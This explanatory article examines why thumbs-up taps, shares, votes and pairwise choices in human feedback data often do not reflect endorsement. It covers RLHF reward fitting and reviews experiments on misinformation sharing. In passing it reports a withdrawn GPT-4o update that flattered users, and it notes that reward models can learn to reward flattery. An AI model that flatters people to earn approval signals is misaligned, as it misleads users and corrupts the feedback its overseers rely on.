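# When clicks, shares, votes and preference choices do not mean endorsement in human feedback data

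## How clicks, votes and choices become training data

A person asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator and taps the thumbs-up icon under the answer. The company that runs the chatbot stores the tap with the conversation, and may later use both to train a new version of the model. Human feedback data includes such records, as well as clicks, shares and votes on social media and the judgements of workers whom AI companies pay to compare answers. Companies use this data to decide which posts appear at the top of a feed and how a chatbot talks. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback from users, most commonly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons.

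The thumbs-up for the rice answer could mean that the person thinks the answer is true, or that it helped them decide what to do with the leftovers, which a wrong answer can also do. The person may also have enjoyed the chatbot's manner, wanted to say goodbye, or tapped by accident. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that people who give a heart to a reply from Meta's AI assistant often do so to end the chat warmly. It can also be unclear what the tap refers to. Participants in user tests by Frik and colleagues disagreed about whether the icons were for rating the latest output or the whole feature. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) describe the same problem on social media in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*. Someone who likes a photograph of a celebrity at the Grammys may like the awards, the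 artist or the dress.

### Endorsement and what resembles it

Endorsement is a person's considered judgement that something is true, good or worth having, which they would stand by on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences shift as they interact with AI, turns this last condition into a formal requirement called reflective endorsement. It is the degree to which a person still supports a course of events when they judge it by the preferences they hold at some later time T. The result depends on the choice of T, because someone can be content with three hours of short videos at midnight but regret them by breakfast.

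Belief is narrower than endorsement, since a person can believe every word of an answer they find useless or unkind. Interest does not require belief, and a reader who doubts a headline about a scandal may still find it interesting. In social signalling, a person acts to influence what others think of them, for instance by sharing a charity appeal to look generous. An inattentive user makes no judgement when a chatbot asks them to choose between two answers, and picks the left one just to dismiss the question. These motives can coexist with endorsement, and the person who shares the appeal may also think the charity deserves the money.

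Preference is closer to endorsement, but the two still differ. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of those values but not the right target for an AI system. The paper also distinguishes judging that something is good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. A reader may think one of two fundraising letters is better written but still want the charity to send the other, because the first exaggerates. A click on the first letter does not show whether the reader thought it was better written or wanted the charity to send it.

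A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do, while a *stated preference* is what the person says they want when asked.

### The signals

Platform engineers often use "engagement" for anything a person can do with an item. Cunningham and colleagues define it to include likes and upvotes as well as clicks and viewing time. When studying endorsement, it helps to split the category in two. An *engagement signal* is a recorded act of attention or spreading, such as a click, a share or a continued chat. An *approval signal* is a recorded act that looks like a positive verdict, such as an upvote, a heart or a choice between two answers.

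| Signal | Who gives it | Effort | Who can see it | What engineers usually take it to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Anyone who browses a feed or search page | Very low | The platform | Interest in the item |
| Time spent | Anyone with the item on screen | None beyond staying | The platform | Interest, and often satisfaction |
| Share | Users with contacts or followers | Low; higher with a comment | The recipients and the platform | The item is worth passing on |
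| Upvote | Members of a forum or similar site | One tap | The platform; other users usually see the total | Quality or agreement |
| Reaction (heart, thumbs-up) | Users of social media and chatbots | One or two taps | Other users on social media; only the company in a private chat | The item was helpful, accurate or moving |
| Pairwise choice | Paid annotators, sometimes chatbot users | Reading two answers, then one click | The company | The chosen answer is the better one |
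| Written rating | Survey respondents, annotators, a few users | Highest | The company; everyone, if it is a public review | The person's stated opinion of the item |

The interpretations in the last column are loose conventions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) list the signals that Meta tried out when training the AI characters people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with a rationale for each. They count a reply as engaging and satisfactory if the user continues the conversation within ten minutes, but a user may also write back because the reply missed the point. They treat a thumbs-up as a sign of a "helpful or accurate response", which combines two different judgments.

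The effort an act takes is some guide to how much it means. Cunningham and colleagues summarise discussions among specialists from platforms and universities, who generally held that more effortful acts better predict retention, meaning whether people keep using the platform. They valued a long comment over a short one, for example, and a repost with text over a bare repost. But people also keep returning to things they would not endorse, so this is weaker support for the effortful signals than it first appears.

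Visibility matters because an audience gives people a reason to perform. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in chatbots largely avoid this problem. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) describe ChatGPT feedback as running one way, from the individual user to the company, with no discussion among users. But they also found that users could not change their feedback after sending it. Endorsement requires a judgement that survives reflection, and a user who approves an answer and later learns it was wrong cannot withdraw the approval.

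Some people consider how the algorithm will respond when they decide what to click. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. They found that users sometimes liked a post to express appreciation and sometimes to get the algorithm to show them more of the same. One participant swiped past posts that bored her instead of pressing "Not interested", because she thought that many such marks might keep a post from people who needed it. The platform recorded her swipe but not her reason for choosing it.

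### From feedback to a trained model

Engineers usually use such signals to shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They start with a language model that can already follow instructions. The rest of the process has three steps, which Lambert (2025) describes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

First, engineers collect feedback. In the classic setup, a paid annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Some interfaces allow a tie, and others offer a five- or eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that even with a scale, engineers commonly record only which answer won and discard the strength of the preference. Feedback from ordinary users typically consists of a single answer, with or without a reaction.

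Second, they fit a reward model to the feedback. The model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a score. It is usually a language model with its word-predicting output layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The engineers adjust the model until its scores predict what people did. A reward model that predicts a user's reaction, such as a heart or a thumbs-up, is a *user signal model*.

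Third, they train the chatbot to score well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, describes this step. The chatbot writes answers to a prompt, and the training software rates them according to the reward signals, then adjusts the chatbot to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Developers generally combine several signals, each with its own weight, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. No human needs to look at the individual answers because the reward model stands in for the people who gave the feedback, so any misreading of their acts in the second step carries over into the third.

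Social media feeds need only the first two steps. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predictions, such as the probability that a user will click on a post and the probability that they will like it. The system then sorts posts that people have already written. A chatbot instead learns to write whatever scores well, including text that nobody had written when the feedback was collected.

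### The two formulas

For pairwise choices, engineers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that converts two scores into the probability of a choice:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for answers A and B, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the scores are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

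Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 people in 100 would choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A single score therefore does not measure how good an answer is on any absolute scale.

Fitting reverses the calculation, estimating the scores from recorded choices. For each choice, the software computes a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen answer. If the person chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If they chose B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and the software makes a larger correction, which narrows A's lead. Over many people, the scores move toward the values that best match the observed proportions. If 73 of 100 annotators choose A, the best-fitting difference between the scores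 is ln(73/27), which is again about 1.

Reactions need another version, because the user saw one answer and there is no rival to compare it with:

P(reaction) = σ(u)

The score u depends on the conversation and the answer. A score of −2.2 gives a probability of about 0.10 that the user reacts, and a score of −1.1 gives about 0.25. The penalty is calculated as before. If the model predicted 0.10 and the user did react, the penalty is −ln 0.10, or 2.30, and the software raises the score. If the user did not react, the penalty is −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, and the software lowers the score slightly. A chatbot trained on this reward will drift towards answers with higher scores.

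Han and colleagues trained their model on a million examples, labelling each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart in ordinary use, so they raised the share of answers with hearts in the training data to 10 per cent. The 0 label covers answers that users disliked, answers they agreed with or relied on without reacting, and answers from people who did not know they could react.

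### The assumption behind both formulas

Both formulas turn acts into scores for content, and the scores measure what engineers intend only if the act reflects a preference about the content. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, break this assumption into three parts for RLHF: each person has a preference about the answer, the task captures that preference, and pooling responses recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept that this is a fair approximation where annotators understand the question the same way, hold stable views and use an interface that does not distort them. Comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one plausibly meet these conditions. Questions about values are harder, partly because some responses are non-attitudes, meaning answers from people with no real opinion. The wording can also divide annotators who do have firm opinions.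 "Helpful" may mean informative to one, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, but the reward model receives the same kind of label from all of them.

An annotator can sincerely prefer the content of one answer without endorsing it. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only the better of the two shown, and both may be wrong. An annotator doing the job properly would pick the less harmful of two bad medical answers without endorsing either.

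Neither formula has a term for motive. If 73 of 100 annotators choose answer A, the fitted difference is about 1, whether they chose it because it is accurate or because it is longer and looks more thorough.

Engineers can reasonably reply that a signal need not be perfect to be useful. Han and colleagues say they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction, and they treat hearts as a practical stand-in. Random error does limited harm. If accidental taps and idle clicks fall equally on good and bad answers, they pull the scores closer together but leave the better answer ahead. The harm is greater when a motive other than endorsement is correlated with a particular feature of the content or its presentation, such as flattery, outrage or a place at the top of the page. The reward model then learns to score that feature highly, and more data of the same kind will reinforce that pattern.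 Whether people's motives are correlated with such features in practice is an empirical question, which can be tested against the evidence on sharing, clicking, voting and paid comparison.

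## Sharing without believing: the experiments

Researchers can test how much sharing reflects belief by asking some people whether a headline is true and others whether they would share it. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) did this with about 1,000 Americans in the first of seven studies in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and included only people who used Facebook or Twitter and would consider sharing political content.

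All participants saw the same 36 headlines from social media, each with its picture and opening sentence. Half were true stories from mainstream outlets, and half were false stories that the fact-checking site Snopes had debunked. Within each half, the researchers balanced headlines favouring Democrats with headlines favouring Republicans. They randomly assigned participants to be asked either whether the claim was accurate or whether they would consider sharing the story online.

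People who judged accuracy called true headlines accurate far more often than false ones, by 55.9 percentage points. Political fit, meaning whether a headline favoured the participant's own party, moved their judgements by only 10.1 points. For people who answered the sharing question the order was reversed. Truth raised their willingness to share by 5.9 points, and political fit raised it by 19.3. The averages for the four kinds of headline follow from the regression coefficients in the supplement to *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*:

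| Headline | Called it accurate | Would consider sharing it |
|---|---|---|
| True, favours own party | 79% | 47% |
| True, favours the other party | 64% | 24% |
| False, favours own party | 18% | 37% |
| False, favours the other party | 13% | 22% |

A feed that ranked these stories by willingness to share would put false stories that favour the reader's party above true stories that favour the other party, although more than three times as many people believed the true ones. Collecting more shares would not correct this error, because the error depends on which party a story favours. A missing share is also poor evidence of disbelief. Most people believed the true stories that favoured the other party, but only about a quarter would consider sharing them.

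One false headline read "Over 500 'Migrant Caravaners' Arrested With Suicide Vests". Of the Republicans asked whether it was accurate, 15.7% said yes. Of those asked instead whether they would consider sharing it, 51.1% said yes. Participants were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the two groups should have held roughly the same beliefs. Even if everyone who thought the headline was accurate would also consider sharing it, about 35 in 100 Republicans would consider sharing it without thinking it was accurate. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) had already found the same kind of gap with claims about the pandemic.

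### Confusion, preference and inattention

Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues consider three explanations for why people share false news. If the cause is confusion, people share a false headline because they believe it. If it is preference, they care less about accuracy than about something else, such as helping their party, and share the headline even if they know it is false. If it is inattention, they care about accuracy and could recognise that the headline is false, but do not think about whether it is true because the feed draws their attention to other things, such as what their followers will like.

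A share means something different under each explanation. A confused person's share reflects a mistaken belief. Someone who knowingly shares a falsehood may stand by sharing it without endorsing the claim. An inattentive person hasn't judged whether the claim is true, and might take the share back after a moment's thought.

Confusion cannot be the whole explanation, because participants were twice as likely to consider sharing false headlines that suited their party as to call them accurate. The researchers' evidence against preference is what people said about themselves. In study 1, participants most often said it was "extremely important" to share only accurate news. In study 2, 401 people rated accuracy as more important to their sharing than whether content was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. This evidence is weaker, since most people know which answer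 sounds responsible. The average answer in study 1 was also lower than the most common one, at about 3.7 on a five-point scale, between "moderately" and "very" important.

The researchers express the inattention explanation as a *limited-attention utility model*. Utility is the benefit that a person expects from an action, here the sharing of an item x:

U(x) = −a₁β_F F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + a_kβ_kC_k(x)

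- F(x) is how false the item seems, from 0 for entirely true to 1 for entirely false.
- C₂(x) to C_k(x) are its other features, such as political fit or humour. Together with falsity there are k features.
- β_F is how much the person dislikes sharing falsehoods, and β₂ to β_k are how much they value each of the other features. These are the person's preferences, and they stay fixed from one decision to the next.
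- Each a is 1 if the person considers that feature in this decision and 0 if they do not. A person can consider only m of the k features at once, so the a values add up to m.

In standard utility theory every a equals 1, because people weigh everything they care about. Here the situation influences which features they consider. A logistic function, like the one engineers use to predict reactions, then turns utility into a probability:

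P(share) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(U(x) + c)))

The constant θ sets how sharply the probability responds to utility, and c raises or lowers the person's general readiness to share.

Suppose an item is completely false, suits the reader's party and is very funny, so all three features equal 1. The reader can consider only two features at a time and shares whenever U is above zero. They give accuracy a weight of 1, political fit 0.8 and humour 0.3. If they think about politics and humour, U is 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so they share the item. If they think about accuracy and politics, U is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so they don't. A reminder about accuracy can therefore stop the share without changing how much the reader cares about each feature.

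Now suppose the reader gives political fit a weight of 1.5 and humour 1.2. U is then positive whichever two features they consider. They share the item even when they are thinking about the fact that it is false, so a reminder has no effect. The preference and inattention explanations therefore predict different effects of reminders, which the later studies test.

When the researchers fitted the model to two of those studies, they estimated that participants valued accuracy at least as much as political fit. They also estimated that, without a reminder, participants considered accuracy in about 40% of decisions in one study and 60% in the other. The method assumes that reminders do not change preferences, so it attributes any effect of a reminder to attention. The percentages also depend on the form of the model. A variant in the supplement, in which people pay more attention to what they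 care about more, fits the data equally well but puts the first study's figure at 7% instead of 40%. The data are therefore consistent with frequent inattention but do not determine how frequent it is.

### Dividing up 100 shares

Study 6 estimates how much of the sharing of false headlines each explanation accounts for. A control group said how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines on Facebook. A second group rated the accuracy of each headline immediately before answering the same question about it. The researchers assumed that nobody in the second group could overlook accuracy.

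Imagine that the control group produces 100 shares of false headlines. A second group of the same size, rating accuracy first, produces only about 49:

1. The 51 shares that disappeared count as inattention, since people dropped them once they had to consider accuracy.
2. Of the remaining 49, about 33 are shares of headlines that the person had just rated accurate. These count as confusion.
3. The other 16 are shares of headlines that the person had just rated inaccurate. These count as knowing choice.

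In symbols, F is the fraction of false headlines that a group would share, and N is the number of false headlines that the second group would share:

inattention = (F_control − F_second) / F_control

confusion = (N_rated accurate / N_second) × (F_second / F_control)

knowing choice = (N_rated inaccurate / N_second) × (F_second / F_control)

Inattention accounted for 51.2% of the shares of false headlines, confusion for 33.1% and knowing choice for 15.8%. On these figures, people believed the headline was accurate in only about a third of these shares. Even then the belief could be weak, because the researchers counted "somewhat accurate" as accurate.

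The main analysis covers about 400 people, so the 95% confidence interval for inattention is wide, from 38% to 62%, and the difference between inattention and confusion is not statistically significant. Pennycook and colleagues had preregistered a simpler test and devised this division after seeing the data.

The subtraction also attributes the extra question's entire effect to inattention. But someone who has just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say, seconds later, that they would share it. If so, some of the 51 missing shares were knowing choices that people no longer wanted to admit, so the subtraction overstates the role of inattention and understates that of knowing choice.

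### Accuracy prompts

Studies 3 to 5 used a lighter reminder called an *accuracy prompt*, a short question or message that makes people think about whether content is true before they decide to share it. At the start of studies 3 and 4, some participants rated the accuracy of a single non-political headline, supposedly as a test for other research. They then said how likely they were to share 24 political headlines. The main outcome was *sharing discernment*, or how much more readily people share true items than false ones.

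The prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 in each study and left willingness to share true ones almost unchanged. Discernment was 2.0 times as large as in the control group in study 3 and 2.4 times as large in study 4.

Study 5 repeated the test with a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. One group began by rating how funny a headline was. Their later sharing did not change, which shows that not just any opening question improves discernment. Asking people how important it was to share only accurate news did improve discernment, though somewhat less than asking them to rate a headline's accuracy.

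Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 experiments on accuracy prompts that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, published or not. Among the 26,863 participants, the prompts cut sharing intentions for false headlines by 10%, from 0.341 to 0.309. Intentions for true headlines went from 0.396 to 0.404, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

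Sharing discernment rose by 72% after a prompt, but only from a gap of about 0.05 to one of about 0.09. Shares collected only from people who had just seen a prompt would be a better indicator of truth, but still a weak one.

Prompts reduced sharing most for the headlines that people found least believable. Across 15 experiments, the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the effect of the prompt was 0.77. The inattention explanation predicts this pattern, since thinking about accuracy should deter people only from sharing headlines they can recognise as doubtful. For the same reason, prompts cannot keep falsehoods that people sincerely believe out of feedback data.

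Pennycook and Rand detected no effect of the prompt among the third of participants who failed most of the attention checks. They measured attention after the prompt, which makes the comparison less secure. Still, the prompt is unlikely to make people reflect if they do not read it, and inattention is also common among paid raters.

### Prompts on Twitter and Facebook

In study 7, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues tested the prompt on Twitter. Their accounts followed people who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing sites that fact-checkers rated as untrustworthy. Of the people who followed back, 5,379 entered the experiment. The researchers sent each of them a private message on a randomly chosen date to ask how accurate a non-political headline was. They then compared the news links these people shared over the next 24 hours with those shared by people who had not yet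 received the message.

The message raised the average trustworthiness of the sources people shared by 4.8% on days when they would have shared any links to rated news. The increase was 2.1% when days without such links were included. The researchers had to abandon their preregistered analyses, which did not handle the days without links correctly. They ran 192 alternative analyses instead, and 82% of them showed a significant improvement.

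The improvement came from retweets without added text, which made up 72% of the sharing. Posts in which people had added a comment or written their own text did not improve. This gives some support to the specialists consulted by Cunningham and colleagues, who valued reposts with text above those without. People who write a comment have probably already thought about the item, so a prompt probably adds less. But the comment may be a rebuttal, so people who share more deliberately do not necessarily approve more of what they share.

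In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024), Lin, Garro and colleagues report two larger trials that delivered prompts as advertisements, one with 33 million Facebook users and the other with 75,763 Twitter users. Among Facebook users who had shared misinformation in the week before the trial, those shown prompts were 2.6% less likely to share any misinformation in the hour after the first advertisement than a control group shown ordinary advertisements. That is about 6 fewer sharers in every 10,000 users. Over the full three weeks, in which the treated group saw about three prompts each, the researchers found no detectable effect. On Twitter, active users who had previously shared misinformation saw about three prompts a day for more than a week and became 3.7% to 6.3% less likely to share content from low-quality sites.

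The trials show that a reminder about accuracy can change what people actually share when they do not know they are in an experiment. The effects are small, but many users scroll past advertisements without reading them, and an unread prompt cannot work. The trials also included misinformation that was more plausible than the fabrications in the surveys, so more of the people who shared it may have believed it. We therefore cannot tell from the Facebook result whether inattentive sharing is common or rare.

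Evidence also comes from outside North America and Europe. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* describes an experiment on Facebook Messenger in which nudges to consider accuracy reduced the sharing of misinformation by 4.9%. Warning flags and suggestions of related articles had no effect.

### Partisans, and the difference between shares and likes

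Researchers have disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on US Republicans. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* is an adversarial collaboration, in which teams on opposing sides of a dispute agree on a joint test. The teams combined 21 studies with 27,828 participants and analysed the data with 70 statistical models, using different definitions of partisanship, exclusion criteria and sets of prompts. In all 70, prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives. In half, the improvement differed significantly by partisanship. When the prompt was a single headline to rate, Democrats improved more.

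Even if an accuracy prompt helps both sides, people may still favour news that fits their views. Pit's *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing* tested this with data from a 16-country experiment on COVID-19 headlines. The analysis separates how well people's sharing distinguishes true from false headlines from how willing they are to share anything. Without a prompt, the score for distinguishing true from false was 0.73. The prompt raised it by 0.11 and made people slightly less willing to share in general. The score was 0.43 lower for headlines that matched a person's attitude to vaccination, and the prompt did not reduce this effect.

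If people still prefer to share certain news after a reminder about accuracy, inattention to accuracy is a poor explanation for that preference. *Moralization and extremism robustly amplify myside sharing* also points to a more stable motive. In 12 experiments with 6,989 people, US participants preferred to share news that favoured their own side, whether it was true or fake, and this preference was stronger on issues they considered morally absolute. People who share for this reason may endorse their side's cause but not the particular story. People can also share stories they do not believe because they want to please an audience or interest others, or out of habit.

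Likes, which signal approval, responded differently from shares to an accuracy prompt. *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders to differentiate news* describes an experiment in which 1,524 Americans scrolled through a simulated feed of true news, false news and social posts. They could share a post, like it, do both or move on. A prompt at the start widened the gap between sharing true and false news by 1.7 percentage points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The gap in likes changed by −0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

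The posts also ranked in opposite orders by shares and likes. Participants shared false news most, followed by true news, political social posts and non-political social posts. They liked non-political social posts most and false news least. A platform that optimised for shares would have promoted the type of post that its users liked least. Since the prompt left liking unchanged, the low number of likes does not mean that people had checked the false stories and rejected them. A like may simply express warmth, which people are more likely to feel towards a friend's holiday photograph than an alarming headline.

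### When the question changes the belief

Asking people whether they believe an item at the moment they share it may be an imperfect remedy, because considering whether to share can affect their answer. Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues (2023), in *The Social Media Context Interferes with Truth Discernment*, showed 3,157 Americans true and false headlines about politics and COVID-19. Some participants judged only accuracy, while others also said whether they would share each headline, either before or after judging its accuracy.

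People asked both whether a headline was accurate and whether they would share it were worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people asked only about accuracy. According to MIT News' *On social media platforms, more sharing means less caring about accuracy*, their discernment was 35% lower if the sharing question came first and 18% lower if it came second. They rated true headlines as less accurate and false headlines as more accurate.

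Epstein and colleagues considered two explanations. People might adjust their accuracy ratings to look consistent with what they had said about sharing, or thinking about sharing might distract them and make their ratings noisier. The researchers concluded that the evidence favoured distraction. In *Social media*, a commentary on the experiment, Reyna (2023) points out that people's ability to recognise the truth was intact, since they did better with the same headlines when nobody asked them about sharing.

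This result complicates the 51/33/16 division. The second group in study 6 also answered both questions with accuracy first, the order that lowered discernment by 18%. If the sharing question led some of them to rate false headlines as accurate, the 33% for confusion includes errors that the procedure caused.

The order of the questions can also make shares look more sincere than they are on an ordinary feed, where users are not asked to judge a claim before sharing it. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* asked Chinese readers to judge each claim before saying whether they would share it. They were more willing to share a false claim when they had mistaken it for a true one, so their sharing followed their beliefs. However, the researchers caution that judging first may have made the readers more attentive to accuracy.

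In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, participants judged the accuracy of news items, then said they would share 11% of the true items and 7% of the false ones. They were more willing to share true news, but a system that treated each unshared item as a rejection would be wrong about most of the true items.

### Wording, hypothetical shares and chosen headlines

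The two questions in study 1 differed in wording as well as subject. People who judged accuracy answered "to the best of your knowledge" about a "claim", whereas the others said whether they "would consider" sharing a "story". The sharing wording makes it easier to say yes without much care. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, tested whether this difference in wording caused the gap. They used both wordings for both kinds of question in three experiments, with 451, 595 and 610 participants in Germany and Britain.

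The careful wording made no difference to accuracy judgements but improved discernment in sharing, so the original wording accounted for part of the gap. In all three experiments, however, people still separated true from false much better when judging accuracy than when deciding whether to share. Bell and Buchner see this as support for the inattention explanation, because people share for several reasons and a cue can draw their attention to accuracy. Their result also matters for collecting feedback, since changing a few words on a button can change what the response measures.

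Survey participants only report what they would share, and the levels they report are far above real ones. In study 1, participants said they would consider sharing 37% of the false headlines that suited their party. On Facebook, 93.5% of the users in the advertising trial had shared no misinformation in the previous week, even though the researchers had deliberately included extra users who shared it repeatedly. The first figure is a percentage of headlines and the second a percentage of people, but survey answers still cannot be used to estimate how often people share falsehoods.

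Hypothetical sharing questions are more useful for comparing headlines than for estimating exact sharing rates. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which the headlines people said they would share were also shared more on Twitter. They also cite an analysis of real sharing on Twitter, in which political alignment predicted shares much better than truth did. The central pattern of study 1 is therefore unlikely to result from asking hypothetical questions, although its exact percentages may.

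The choice of headlines also makes the comparison understate how much truth contributes to sharing in general. The false headlines came from a fact-checking site, and fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are already spreading, so these were unusually shareable. The true ones were ordinary news, and Pennycook and Rand note that people in such studies rated only about 60% of the true headlines as accurate.

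PsyPost's *New research suggests truth has a natural competitive edge over misinformation* describes four experiments that avoided this selection. People or a language model wrote new messages based on information that was supposed to be true or false. Other participants rated the messages and were more likely to share the true ones, though truth was not their main reason. The small effect of 5.9 points therefore applies to the headlines in study 1, and other material could produce a larger one. But when people share a true message mainly because it is interesting, sharing it still does not express a judgement that it is true.

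### Does a prompt reveal a preference or create one?

Under the inattention explanation, people already want to share only accurate news, and a prompt reminds them of this. A more sceptical explanation is that people infer from the prompt what the researchers value and try to look careful. Prompts reduce sharing most for the least plausible headlines, but this does not distinguish between the two explanations, because someone trying to look careful would also drop those headlines first.

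Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, offer two replies to the concern that accuracy prompts work by making people want to look respectable. In one survey experiment, they told participants that other people thought it important to share only accurate news. This should have created more pressure to look respectable than rating a single headline does, but it had no effect on discernment. The Twitter users in study 7, who did improve, did not know that researchers were watching them. In studies 3 and 4, the prompt also did not change how important people said accuracy was to them, though it might have if it had created a new value.

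The Twitter result is the most persuasive of these because nobody in that study was trying to please an experimenter. A stranger's question about accuracy could still make people more self-conscious about what their followers will think, but the simplest interpretation is that some people shared links they wouldn't have shared if they had thought for a moment.

PsyPost's *Truth sensitivity has a surprisingly minor role in misinformation susceptibility* describes an experiment in which participants had either seven seconds to respond to a headline or as long as they liked. More time improved their judgements of truth but not their decisions about sharing, so haste does not seem to be the main problem. The inattention explanation fits this result, because people may spend the extra time thinking about something other than accuracy. The preference explanation fits at least as well, because more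 time does not help people who do not want to select for truth.

The dispute over prompts does not affect the finding that shares are poor evidence of belief, because that finding comes from the comparison in study 1 and its replications, which used no prompt. It does affect the further inference that people would disown many of their shares on reflection. That inference relies on prompts and on the accuracy ratings in study 6, so it is sound only to the extent that those questions brought out what people already valued.

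## Sharing to please an audience, to interest others or by habit

There is evidence that whether people share a claim depends on who is watching, how remarkable the claim would be if it were true, and how often they have shared things before. None of these would matter if people shared only what they believed. The evidence is much stronger for some of these factors than for others.

### The people watching

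Someone who wants to please an audience will share different stories with different audiences, even if their beliefs stay the same. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) tested this prediction in a study of real Twitter users and two experiments with imagined audiences.

The Twitter study covered 1,308 American Democrats and Republicans. They told a survey company which party they supported and how they thought most of their followers leaned, and let researchers collect the news links they had posted. Marie and Petersen classified each link by which party its outlet favoured and whether the outlet was known for publishing false stories.

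Users who thought their followers were like-minded shared more links from real news outlets that favoured their own party. The researchers' model predicts about 8 such links from a user who sees their followers as completely opposed to them politically, and about 48 from one who sees them as completely like-minded. For outlets that favour the opposing party, the prediction falls from about 11 links to 1. Users who thought they had an audience of opponents thus showed no preference for their own side's news. But most users thought their followers shared their politics, so the estimates for hostile audiences are based on few people.

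The results for outlets known for false stories changed with the list of outlets and the statistical method. Links to these outlets were rare, at about 0.4 per user compared with 17 for real news outlets, which makes any pattern hard to detect. The study also cannot show that the audience caused the sharing, since people may choose to follow accounts that already post news they like.

The experiments deal with this problem by assigning audiences at random. In the first, 1,735 people imagined belonging to a Facebook group about a hobby, such as a sport. Marie and Petersen told some that the members were strongly Democratic and others that they were strongly Republican. They told both sets of participants that the members praised people who agreed with them and could be mean to those who did not. Participants then rated how likely they would be to share 24 political stories and two non-political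 ones with the group.

People were modestly more willing (by 0.29 standard deviations) to share stories that favored their own party when the group shared their politics. The audience had no detectable effect on their willingness to share non-political stories or, overall, stories that favored the other party. Participants therefore held back their own side's news from opponents, but did not try to win them over with news they would like.

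The second experiment, with 1,637 people, added a politically mixed audience and asked participants whether they would potentially share each of 16 stories or never share it. Participants were 12 percentage points more willing to share stories that suited their party with a like-minded audience than with an audience of opponents. The effect was 17 points for true stories that did not attack the other party and 6 points for false stories that did. Willingness to share with the mixed audience fell in between, which suggests that people were both seeking approval from their own side and avoiding trouble with the other.

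Participants also rated possible reasons for each decision. They gave the most weight to whether a story was true, whether it affirmed their moral convictions and whether the group could help them check it. On average, they leaned towards disagreeing that they would share a story to be liked. But they rated this reason 0.44 standard deviations higher with a like-minded audience than with opponents, while they rated the story's truth equally with both. People may underrate a motive they find unflattering or do not notice.

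Marie and Petersen caution that they did not measure whether participants believed the stories, so they cannot tell whether people shared false ones because they believed them, because they were inattentive, or knowingly. Their default interpretation is that people share false news because they find it true or plausible enough. But belief cannot explain the 12-point difference between randomly assigned groups. A more serious weakness is that participants read instructions saying the group would like them if they posted what it wanted to hear. Some may have played along, so the effect may be smaller on an ordinary feed.

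People may also choose not to share a story because of who would see it. For example, a Democrat who doesn't share a story with a group of Republicans may still fully believe it.

Wanting approval from one's own side is different from disliking the other side. In an experiment by Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024), improving people's feelings about opposing partisans had no measurable effect on their intentions to share true or false news. If hostility were the main reason for partisan sharing, warmer feelings should have reduced it.

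### Interesting if true

A parent who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the school's water is contaminated may still forward a warning about it, because the warning would matter a great deal if it were true. Psychologists call this quality *interestingness-if-true*. It differs from ordinary interest because a reader who is sure that a claim is false may find it dull but still recognise that it would be fascinating if true.

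Researchers tested the idea in three preregistered experiments with 904 participants. Participants read a mix of true and fake news items. They rated each one for accuracy and for interestingness-if-true, and said whether they would pass it on. A higher rating on either scale went with a greater readiness to share the item, so both qualities seem to matter to people. Participants rated fake news as less accurate than true news but more interesting if true. Overall, they were still more willing to share the true news.

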